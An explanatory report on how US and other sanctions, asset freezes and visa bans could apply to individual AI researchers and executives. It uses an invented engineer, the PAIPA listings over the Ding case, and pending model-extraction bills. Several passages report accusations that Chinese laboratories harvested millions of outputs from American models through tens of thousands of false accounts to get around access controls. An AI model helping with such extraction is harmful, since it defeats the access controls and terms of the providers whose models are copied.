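# Sanctions and Travel Bans on Individual AI Engineers, Executives and Researchers

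## What happens to a person who is designated?

Individual sanctions are penalties that a government imposes on named people, most of them foreigners beyond the reach of its courts. For much of the twentieth century, sanctions meant embargoes on whole countries. After the embargo on Iraq impoverished ordinary Iraqis in the 1990s, the UN Security Council and Western governments increasingly targeted particular ministers, arms dealers and financiers, freezing their property and refusing them entry. They have since used the same measures against nuclear scientists, hackers and company founders.

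AI engineers, executives and researchers are possible targets too. A government that wants to punish the theft of a model, the smuggling of chips or the breach of some future AI agreement can sanction the company or the people who did the work. It is unclear what sanctioning the people would achieve. A researcher who could work in several countries has a lot to lose from a listing, and the threat may keep her away from a forbidden project. But once she is listed, she can no longer leave for a job abroad, and the state project at home may then be her only possible employer.

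Officials designate a person by putting their name on a sanctions list, usually without a trial. In the United States, the main list is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. The list holds thousands of names, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

Suppose that OFAC designates Lin, an invented engineer who trains language models at a state-backed laboratory in Hefei. The laboratory pays her in yuan through a Chinese bank, and her flat, savings, husband and daughter are all in Hefei. She also has about $6,000 in a California account from a postdoctoral year, an email address with an American provider, a half-written paper with a former colleague in Boston, and a vague plan to apply for jobs abroad. Nobody arrests her on the day she is listed, US law requires nothing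 of the laboratory, and her next salary arrives on time. But she loses access to the California account and probably to the email address, and she may have to abandon the paper. She also loses most of her prospects of working abroad.

### The asset freeze

Most US asset freezes are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president block property in which a foreign national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Congress can also order the president to impose sanctions, as it did for significant theft of trade secrets in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

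OFAC explains that a blocked person keeps title to frozen property but cannot withdraw, transfer or otherwise use it without permission. Lin's bank must put her $6,000 in a separate interest-bearing account and report it within ten business days. Property is defined broadly and includes shares, debts, land, goods and interests that have not yet fallen due. An American courier holding a parcel in which Lin has an interest must keep it and may not return it to the sender.

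For most designated people, the ban on dealings matters more than the frozen money. A typical order bars Americans from giving a listed person funds, goods or services, or receiving them from that person. So a California start-up cannot hire Lin, even to work from Hefei, and an American cloud company cannot rent her a server. The ban applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. It does not apply to Lin's Chinese employer, which is why it still pays her salary.

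The penalties apply mostly to people who deal with Lin. An American who does so faces a civil fine of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and in a criminal case up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. These figures come from the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Prost v. Trump complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit by three sanctioned judges. Lin commits no offence by being on the list, though she may break US law if she causes an American to violate the sanctions.

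OFAC can lift parts of the ban through general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions may use, and specific licences, for which a person has to apply. European freezes work similarly. They bind EU nationals, people in the EU and those who do business there, according to the European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)*. The owner of a frozen house may not sell it or rent it out, according to *What types of sanctions are in place*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). National authorities may release money for food, rent, medicine and the needs of dependent relatives, under the regulation reproduced in Eurlexa (2022).

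### Visa bans, the Entity List and secondary sanctions

An SDN listing usually brings a visa ban with it. The president may suspend the entry of foreigners whose presence would harm US interests, a power with roots in a wartime law of 1918, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Suspend Entry of Aliens Under 8 U.S.C. § 1182(f)*. Obama (2011), in *Proclamation 8693*, used it to bar people under UN travel bans or IEEPA sanctions from entering as immigrants or visitors. Consular and border officials enforce the ban, which applies only to the United States. Lin can still fly to Singapore or Paris unless those governments list her too, whereas a UN travel ban would oblige every member state to refuse her entry. If her own government stopped her from leaving, that would be an exit ban. Some entry restrictions apply to groups rather than named individuals, such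 as Proclamation 10043, which bars certain Chinese students and researchers because of their affiliations.

The Commerce Department runs the Entity List under export-control law, separately from the Treasury's sanctions. It names companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The rule applies to whoever holds the product, so a distributor in Malaysia with American AI chips must obey it just as the manufacturer must. An entry does not freeze a person's assets. If Lin were on this list alone, she could keep her California account, apply for a visa and take a fee from an American company, but she could not receive a controlled chip without a licence. Engineers rarely buy their own chips, so an entry for the laboratory would hurt her work far more than an entry for her. China now has a close equivalent, the Controlled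 Party List, to which it added 82 entities in 2025, according to *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* by the American law firm WilmerHale.

Secondary sanctions are aimed at banks and companies outside the United States, most of whose business US law does not govern. The US government threatens to penalise a foreign bank if it deals with a blocked person. At worst, the bank could lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs in order to handle dollars. OFAC acknowledges that explicit threats of this kind were once limited to a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, and have become more common. Even without such threats, most programmes have always allowed OFAC to list foreigners who give "material support" to a listed person. A bank will readily give up one engineer's current account to protect its dollar business. Secondary sanctions are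 the one measure that could reach Lin's salary, if her own bank has enough dollar business to worry about.

### How a designation differs from an indictment

A designated person can also be indicted, and news reports tend to confuse the two. An indictment accuses someone of a crime. In US federal cases, a grand jury has to find probable cause, and prosecutors then have to prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can respond to the evidence and may be acquitted.

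Officials designate a person on the basis of an administrative file, parts of which may be secret, without finding them guilty of anything. The person commonly learns of the designation when their name is published. OFAC lists people for their status as well as their conduct, and gives a close family relationship to a blocked person as an example. A designation has no set end date because it is not a criminal sentence. The listed person can petition OFAC for removal or sue in an American court. The reasons OFAC gives for removing people include changed behaviour, death, and the original grounds no longer existing.

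An indictment and a designation also affect travel differently. If American prosecutors had indicted Lin, she would risk arrest and extradition in any country that cooperates with them, including France if she went to a conference in Paris. With only a designation, she can attend the conference, though she may have trouble paying for the hotel. An indictment may have no practical effect for decades on someone who never leaves home, whereas a designation freezes any property within its reach on the first day.

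### What a listed scientist can still publish

IEEPA has an exemption for "informational materials" that matters a good deal to researchers. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using the act to regulate or ban the import or export of such materials, and the Free Trade in Ideas Act of 1994 extended the protection to newer media, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024). Lin may keep posting papers on public servers. Americans may read, cite and build on them, and an American journal may accept a finished article.

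The exemption is harder to use for unfinished work, because OFAC has read it as covering works that already exist and has treated help with making a new one as a service. For some countries, OFAC filled part of this gap with general licences. Its *Syrian Sanctions Regulations* (2015) permitted, within limits, transactions that support the publishing and marketing of manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers. The Iranian licence, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), excludes customised services such as consulting or design, even where the provider delivers them as information. Each licence applies only to its own sanctions programme, so a scientist whom OFAC lists under a different one must rely on an equivalent licence, if one exists, or apply for a specific licence.

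A colleague in Boston who debugs Lin's code, runs experiments for their joint paper or lends her computing time is arguably supplying a service to a blocked person, and could be penalized for it. The rules on speaking at conferences are also unclear. Morgan Lewis reported in December 2024 that OFAC was becoming less strict about events with sanctioned speakers, but in October 2025 Kimberly Prost, a sanctioned judge, could not give a keynote address at Fordham University in New York, even by video.

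American courts have started to widen the protection, but so far only for Americans. In July 2025 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the government could not punish two American lawyers for giving expert advice and training to the International Criminal Court, because the sanctions order restricted protected speech. The ruling covers only those two people. The husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, a sanctioned UN rapporteur, won an injunction in May 2026, but the appeals court in Washington suspended it, and two of its judges suggested that a foreigner acting abroad may have no First Amendment protection at all. This account comes from Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, whose author was one of the two plaintiffs in Furman's case and is not neutral, though the holdings are clear. On this reasoning, Lin's co-author might win the right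 to work with her even though Lin had no such right herself. Training a model alongside a listed engineer also looks much less like speech than the legal advice in the lawyers' case.

### Why the same listing costs people different amounts

A listed person loses roughly whatever part of their life depended on the listing country, so someone with few ties there loses little. Sanctions on states follow a similar pattern. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and when do sanctions work?* that sanctions on countries reach their goal about a third of the time, but almost half the time when trade between the two sides had exceeded 10% of the target's GDP.

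For Lin, losing access to the $6,000 in her account is a nuisance. How much she loses with her plan depends on how serious she was about it, and no compliance officer will record that loss.

If a listed executive owns shares in an American company, the company must block those shares and pay any dividends into a blocked account at a US institution (OFAC, 2018). The executive still owns the shares but cannot sell them. OFAC also blocks any entity in which listed people together own 50% or more, even if the entity itself is not on the list. A company would therefore be blocked if two listed founders each held 25%, but not if its only listed owner held 12%. An executive who expects to be listed has a strong reason to sell early or move the holding somewhere safer, so the threat of sanctions may succeed or fail before any listing.

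The visa ban and the ban on services harm an academic researcher far more than the asset freeze, because they cut off conferences in North America, co-authors with American employers, and cloud credits. A university lawyer who is unsure about the publishing rules will also tend to advise against publishing with the researcher. A procurement agent, who buys controlled goods for a barred user through front companies, may not care about any of these losses, but he needs banks. A freeze backed by secondary sanctions directly damages his livelihood, at least until he finds a bank that does not recognise him behind a new company name.

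An asset freeze has little effect on people with few assets in the country that imposes it, as China's sanctions on American defence executives show. On 26 December 2025, a week after Washington announced large arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing listed 20 US defence-related companies and 10 executives (Fortune, 2025). The sanctions freeze their movable and immovable property in China, forbid people and organisations there to do business with them, and bar the executives from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, according to *China puts sanctions on US defense firms, execs* (Zhou, 2025). These terms are severe on paper, but executives who sell weapons for Taiwan's defence seldom own property in China. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril and the best known of the ten, called his listing a "Christmas gift". *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (Bloomberg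 Government, 2025) called the measures largely symbolic, and WilmerHale agreed.

The law firm cautions, however, that the same measures could in future hurt executives who do have ties to China, and it singles out Chinese-Americans. This matters for AI because many researchers have a degree from one country, a job in another and parents in a third. If Beijing listed a Chinese-born engineer at an American laboratory, the engineer might lose a family flat and the chance to visit a sick parent, while the same order might have little effect on a colleague without ties to China.

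### What sanctioned court officials lost

The fullest recent evidence on how a listing affects daily life comes from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump signed an order against the court in February 2025 over its investigations of American and Israeli officials. By August 2026 the United States had listed nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, a trial lawyer and the former chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. They have salaries in Europe and careers across several continents, and they rely on American services in daily life, so they resemble an internationally mobile AI researcher much more than Lin does.

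Prost, a Canadian, discovered at home that Amazon had cancelled her account. "Alexa was dead," she recalled of her voice assistant in The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025). The three judges list other effects in their complaint. HSBC froze Prost's account in Manhattan. Her credit cards stopped working, including those from banks outside the United States, so she relies on cash when she travels outside Canada and the EU. Google and Expedia limited or closed her accounts. Her health insurer accepts her premiums but refuses her claims. Solomy Balungi Bossa, a Ugandan judge, lost access to savings she had held since 2003 at the UN's credit union in New York, and has trouble reaching her personal Google email. Reine Alapini-Gansou, from Benin, lost her health insurance and the use of her French bank card.

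News reports support the accounts of harm given by litigants, who have reason to emphasize it. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Khan's banks closed his accounts, the United States revoked his visa and Microsoft cancelled his court email address. *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026) describes the French judge Nicolas Guillou as a pariah for American companies from the day he was listed, 20 August 2025.

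Much of this happened in Europe, where the sanctions do not bind European banks as such. Prost had transfers rejected when paying European bills from a European account. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Dutch bank abruptly cancelled the credit card of the Peruvian judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, who described this as "over-compliance". Banks that fear losing access to dollars would be expected to act this way. In practice, the reach of a US listing therefore depends on how nervous foreign institutions are, which Washington can neither measure precisely nor easily stop.

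Sanctions also affect the families of designated people. Alapini-Gansou's son gave up plans to attend law school in the United States. Albanese's daughter, an American citizen, needed a Treasury licence for some dealings with her mother, and a trial court counted this as part of her injury, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The government can issue licences quickly when it wants to avoid a legal fight. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the court, received one just over a week after he sued.

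In October 2026 Washington extended the sanctions to the International Criminal Court as a whole. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the measures cut the court off from dollars, financial services and American technology companies, and give US businesses six months to end their ties with it. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, treats the six months as an ultimatum to the court and its supporters. The pressure on individuals had evidently not achieved what the administration wanted. Judges say that the sanctions will not influence their decisions. Some could not have complied even if they had wanted to. The State Department listed Prost in August 2025, for example, for a March 2020 ruling in a matter she no longer handled. If a government listed an engineer for a model her team had already trained, she too would have no conduct left to change and no obvious way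 to earn her removal from the list.

### Three purposes, and how often sanctions achieve them

Biersteker and van Bergeijk distinguish three purposes of sanctions: to coerce the target into changing their behaviour, to constrain their ability to carry on, and to signal disapproval to the target and to others who might do the same. In Lin's case, coercion succeeds if she leaves the laboratory. Constraint succeeds if the laboratory makes slower progress because she cannot get hardware, advice or collaborators, regardless of her views. The signal is meant for engineers who have not yet taken similar jobs. A listing can fail at one of these purposes and still succeed at another.

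The best-known attempt to measure all three is by the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials that met under the Graduate Institute in Geneva between 2009 and 2016, according to the Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. The group divided all the targeted sanctions that the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014, which made up 23 country regimes, into 63 episodes and judged each episode against each purpose the sanctions had, the Graduate Institute says. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's codebook (2019) shows that the group also coded each episode on a fixed list of variables, including whether a permanent member of the Security Council was directly involved.

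Sanctions meant to coerce were effective 10% of the time, compared with 27% for those meant to constrain or to signal. Each group had at most 63 episodes, so 10% is about six successes, and the rate would change noticeably if the coders had judged a handful of episodes differently.

They also describe cases quite unlike the listing of an engineer. The Consortium studied UN measures, which bind every member state. It scored whole episodes in conflicts and political crises, where asset freezes often ran alongside arms embargoes, peacekeeping and negotiation. Nobody scored what happened to each person on the lists. A unilateral American or Chinese listing leaves more countries open to its target, which should make both coercion and constraint harder. Some of the conditions for success also apply to individual listings. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that narrow demands work better than vague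 ones, that about 40% of the successes in changing behaviour come in the first year, and that people with strong ideological commitments are almost impossible to coerce.

The rates provide almost no evidence about deterrence, because the Consortium counted only sanctions that the UN imposed. A researcher who turned down a job for fear of being listed would not appear in the data. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, and cite reports that the threat helped persuade Yemen's President Saleh to step down in 2012. If they are right, the 10% rate largely reflects targets whom the threat had already failed to persuade.

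## Has anyone been designated over AI so far?

The United States has sanctioned companies, but no individuals, over the theft of AI technology. On 19 October 2026, the State Department listed five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which it had first used eight months earlier against a Russian dealer in hacking tools. It sanctioned a person in that earlier case, but the case did not involve AI.

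The other cases are threats and proposals. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions, and a think tank has suggested considering sanctions on their leaders too. Two bills in Congress would cover individual engineers. The US government does not appear to have listed any researcher for building a model.

### Whom PAIPA covers

Congress passed the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* in December of that year, and it became law on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to send Congress an annual report identifying foreign people and organisations in any of these groups:

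- those who knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets
- those who gave significant financial, material or technological support to such a theft, or supplied goods or services for it
- entities that belong to, or act for, anyone in the two groups above
- chief executives and board members of foreign entities that stole, benefited or gave support.

The theft must have happened after the act became law. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, or be reasonably likely to cause one. "Knowingly" covers people who knew what was happening and people who should have known. The act uses the criminal-law definition of a trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not define "significant"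 or "theft".

The president can list a company's chief executive and directors because of the jobs they hold. The report must assess whether they took part in the theft or gained from it, but the president may list them either way. Lin, the engineer in Hefei, sits on no board, so the president could list her only for her own conduct. If her laboratory had received stolen files and she had used them to train a model, she might count as someone who benefited. It would be enough that she should have known where the files came from.

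The penalty for individuals is fixed. The president must freeze their property, and they become ineligible for a visa, admission to the United States or any other immigration benefit. Officials can also revoke their existing visas.

For an entity, the president must choose at least five of twelve measures. Most are financial or commercial: an asset freeze, a place on the Entity List, bans on foreign exchange dealings, bank transfers and significant American investment, a limit of $10 million a year on loans from US banks, and exclusion from government contracts. The president can also deny the entity support from the Export-Import Bank, have American officials oppose loans to it from international lenders, and, if it is a bank, stop it from handling US government debt or funds. The last two measures apply to people. The president can bar the entity's officers, principals and controlling shareholders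 from the United States, and can impose any of the twelve measures on its principal executives.

The act does not apply to anyone inside the United States, or to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, so prosecutors would have to handle the case of an insider who steals from an American employer while living in California. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest if he tells Congress within 15 days. The act expires in January 2030 and contains no procedure by which a listed person can earn removal. However, it ties the penalties to the "most recent" annual report, so someone left out of the next report might argue that the penalties have lapsed.

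The government used the act on nobody for three years, although on paper the president has little choice about imposing sanctions. That duty begins only when he determines that somebody belongs in the report, and the act leaves that decision to him. In October 2024, Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Imminent* (2024) still treated it as unclear how much proof of theft the State Department would want, whether it would issue regulations, and whether a court would have to find theft first.

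### The Russian exploit broker

PAIPA has been used twice so far, both times after a criminal conviction. The act does not require a conviction, but having one means the State Department does not have to establish the theft.

The thief in the first case was Peter Williams, a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He took at least eight components of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) and sold them to a buyer in Russia for $1.3 million, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). He pleaded guilty and received 87 months in prison. The Treasury identified the buyer as Operation Zero, a St Petersburg brokerage that advertises exploits to customers including the Russian government.

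On 24 February 2026 the State Department designated Operation Zero, its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under PAIPA. *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, lists the terms. The two companies received five of the measures available under PAIPA: the asset freeze, the limit on loans, and the bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment. Zelenyuk received the asset freeze and visa ban that are mandatory for individuals. The department said he had probably set up the Emirati company partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

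The Treasury listed the same three names that day under an older executive order on malicious cyber activity, and added three more people and another company. That order already froze any assets Zelenyuk had within US jurisdiction, so PAIPA probably had little further practical effect on him. The PAIPA listing did show that the State Department will name the head of a company along with the company. But Zelenyuk deals in code that other people write and steal, which makes him more like a procurement agent than an AI engineer.

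### The Ding case

Ding worked on software at Google while secretly working with two companies in China. He copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the systems Google uses to train its AI models, including hardware blueprints and software platforms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

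In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will do so, and the judge found that prosecutors had proved neither. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the ruling removed the counts with the longer maximum sentences, since each espionage count carried up to 15 years and each theft count up to 10.

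On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to a 2026 Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, while Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

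Seven weeks after the sentence, the State Department sanctioned five companies. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the grounds for each listing. Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and promoted it as able to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure in China. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a programme for start-ups, had given Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake, and the department listed it for supporting the theft. The department listed the other three, two MiraclePlus funds and a company that one of the funds owns, only because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

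OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) puts the entities on a menu-based sanctions list that is separate from the SDN List. The entries for the two funds and the company beneath them list the same five measures imposed on Operation Zero. Those measures do not include the exclusion of corporate officers or sanctions on principal executives. OFAC also issued a licence that lets people wind down existing business with some of the blocked entities.

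Ding himself is not named because PAIPA does not apply to anyone in the United States, and a judge there had just sent him to prison. If he leaves the country after serving his sentence and before the act expires, that exclusion would no longer apply to him.

The department's reason for leaving out MiraclePlus's leadership is less clear. It had found that the firm supported the theft, and the act covers the chief executive and directors of any foreign entity found to have done so, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. The department could also have used either of the menu's measures against officers. It may have doubted that a seed investor's directors knew what Ding had taken, or preferred not to provoke Beijing further. China's commerce ministry still called the listings "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", ABC News reported.

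Such a listing can affect people who are not on it. An incubator in Beijing now has a reason to turn away a founder who advertises what he saw inside Google, and a start-up that has already taken MiraclePlus's money may have to explain this to American investors. That could deter some theft, but it might just as easily make life harder for engineers who left American companies with nothing but their experience, since an investor cannot easily tell them apart from Ding.

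The case also shows that the penalty depends heavily on where a person is. Ding stayed in the United States and went to prison, though not for long. If he had moved to Shanghai before the FBI reached him, he could have avoided prison, and the government might have listed him instead. Someone who had already decided to build a company in China might have preferred an asset freeze and a lifetime of trouble with American visas to prison.

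### The threats of July 2026

The Ding case concerned stolen documents, but most of the recent argument about sanctions is about model extraction, also known as adversarial distillation. This means training one AI model on the outputs of another against the owner's terms, often through false accounts. An article in Just Security describes the accusations that American developers made in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through over 24,000 false accounts.

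In April the White House promised in a memorandum to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The threat became more specific after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He added that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) also reported the threat. On 22 July Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and mentioned the Entity List, according to IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions*.

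These statements were aimed at firms and their models. Bessent did not threaten the people who run the laboratories or work in them, at least in the remarks these outlets quoted.

The government also had not yet made its case in public. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the US trade representative and a senior State Department official joined Bessent in alleging theft, while Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said that distillation has legitimate uses. The same week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.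 The listings three months later concerned Ding's theft from Google, for which the government had a conviction.

### A proposal to look at the laboratories' leaders

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the government "assess the merits" of designating DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax "and their principals" under PAIPA, along with anyone else who carries out or facilitates extraction. It does not call for sanctions on anyone. The memo also suggests considering the companies for the Entity List and developing a defensive standard for the industry.

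IAPS argues that the laboratories presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service but expected trivial consequences. Companies can close accounts, but new ones replace them. Anthropic traced about 20,000 of the 24,000 accounts to a single network run by a commercial reseller, and found that MiniMax switched to a newly released model within 24 hours. In IAPS's view, only a government can impose a penalty large enough to deter the laboratories. PAIPA would also cover the resellers, because they supply technological support.

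The legal difficulty is whether distillation counts as "theft". A developer keeps its model's weights secret but sells the model's answers to anyone with an account, so no single answer is a trade secret. IAPS suggests that capabilities extracted from many answers might together qualify. It admits that this would be a novel interpretation and that experts disagree about how much distillation helps. If the State Department accepted the theory, it would do so without the criminal verdict that supported both of its earlier actions. A listed founder could then sue on the non-frivolous ground that nobody had stolen anything.

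The memo does not define "principal." If the term means chief executives and directors, PAIPA already allows the president to list them because of their positions. The engineers who wrote the scripts and created the false accounts would be harder to list, because the president would have to identify them and determine that they knowingly took part. The public accusations mostly name companies.

Under OFAC's 50% ownership rule, sanctioning a founder who is the majority owner of a laboratory would also block the laboratory, even if the sanction was intended as a milder step. Many American firms have built products on Chinese models whose weights are free to download, and blocking the laboratory behind a model would raise hard questions about whether those firms could keep using it.

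### The two bills on model extraction

Bills in both chambers of Congress would remove the argument about trade secrets by making extraction itself a ground for sanctions. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the House on 15 April 2026. In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats led by Bill Hagerty introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. The two bills share much of their text but differ on how much choice the president would have. The table compares them, as introduced, with PAIPA.

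| | PAIPA | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Significant theft of trade secrets | Model extraction | Model extraction |
| Individuals covered? | Yes, including executives because of their position | Yes: "any foreign person or entity" | Yes: "person" means an individual or entity |
| Asset freeze | Required for individuals, optional for entities | Optional | Required |
| Visa ban | Required for individuals | None | None |
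| Entity List | Optional | A committee votes on each entity | Required for entities |

The House bill's term "entity of concern" covers individuals, because its definition includes any foreign person. The bill would also create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of "specific individuals and entities". The Senate bill uses "person of concern" and states that a person can be an individual. It is also clearer about resellers of false accounts, whom it defines as foreign persons. The House bill calls them foreign entities, which leaves room to argue that a lone broker is not covered.

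Neither bill lets the president list executives merely because of their position. Officials would have to identify a chief executive as having conducted or, for the public list, directed an attack. An engineer such as Lin would therefore be in much the same legal position as her boss. In practice she might be worse off, since her name is more likely to be in the code.

The Senate bill defines extraction broadly. It covers getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms of service that forbid customers to train other models on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries or from the use of coordinated accounts. The bill sets no minimum scale and, unlike PAIPA, does not require the harm to be significant. Anyone who carries out an attack from outside the United States, not just from China or Russia, becomes a person or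 entity of concern unless they are a US citizen or permanent resident. Read literally, the bill would oblige the president to freeze the American assets of a doctoral student in Lyon who trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms, if the Commerce Department identified her. The department would almost certainly choose not to, but she would be protected only by its discretion.

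The lack of a visa ban is odd because admission to the United States matters more to most researchers than an American bank account. The House bill has an exception for admitting foreigners on UN business, although it bars nobody from entering, so the drafters may have copied the exception from another sanctions law. An order carrying out either bill could still impose a ban by invoking Obama's 2011 proclamation, which suspends the entry of people under IEEPA sanctions.

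### Should the sanctions be optional?

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* also favours sanctions on the laboratories, but defends the House version. It argues that the aim is to change the laboratories' behaviour and that discretion gives the president leverage. He can withhold a sanction while a laboratory closes its false accounts and offers verifiable commitments, or include it in wider negotiations with Beijing. A mandatory trigger would rule this out. The article also expects the required assessments to put evidence on the record, which would help because the public does not yet know how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation.

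This argument fits a company better than a person. Moonshot could negotiate over its future conduct, but an engineer who ran a set of queries last spring has little to offer except her resignation. The Senate bill has no procedure for lifting sanctions on someone who has stopped, only a waiver, and the president must first certify to Congress that the waiver serves the national interest. Under the House bill, the president could decide not to sanction her, or wait to see whether she left, which is a real advantage if the purpose is to draw people out of such projects.

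The case for mandatory sanctions is that the government may never impose optional ones. Just Security acknowledges a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. But the record of PAIPA suggests that the word "shall" in a law does not guarantee that sanctions will follow. The BLADE Act would have the Commerce Department determine "which, if any" foreigners had carried out attacks. If the department wanted to avoid a confrontation, it could report that it had found none, or name companies and leave out their staff. Both bills would add a 180-day deadline for the assessment and a public list, so an omission would at least be visible.

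The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283 on 22 April. In June Huizenga proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department and keep the sanctions optional. Unless it passes as part of the defence bill, H.R. 8283 still needs to pass the full House and the Senate. The BLADE Act was first referred to a Senate committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

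### Chip smugglers and propagandists

PAIPA covers only trade secrets, so its two uses are not a full count of people sanctioned in connection with AI. A government could use its sanctions on Russia, weapons procurement or election interference to list a broker who smuggles AI chips or a propagandist who fills fake news sites with machine-written stories. OFAC sorts its lists by programme, not technology, so such cases are hard to count, and the Ding listings don't show that there are none.

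Some of the people accused over chips have faced criminal investigations or charges. The Next Web mentions an Nvidia employee whom Taiwanese prosecutors detained in a smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who faces charges over exports to China. Prosecution is the natural choice when the authorities can arrest the suspect, as they could with Williams and Ding, while sanctions are more useful against buyers abroad.

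When a government designates a smuggler or a propagandist, it is punishing evasion or deception, neither of which requires knowing how to train a model. Such a case would give a researcher at a Chinese laboratory little reason to expect to be designated herself.

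## Did sanctions on nuclear scientists change what they did?

Governments have been sanctioning people for building centrifuges since 2006, which makes Iran's nuclear scientists the closest precedent for sanctions on AI researchers. Most of the sanctioned scientists whose later careers are known stayed in state service, and some rose to higher posts. The United States also wanted to deter younger scientists from joining the programme, but it is much harder to find out what they decided.

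### How travel notification became a travel ban

In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. Iran refused, and in December the Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* imposed sanctions, with an annex naming 12 people. Seven worked on the nuclear programme, four on missiles and one on both. They included Mohammad Qannadi, who ran research at the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, and the construction manager at the Natanz enrichment site.

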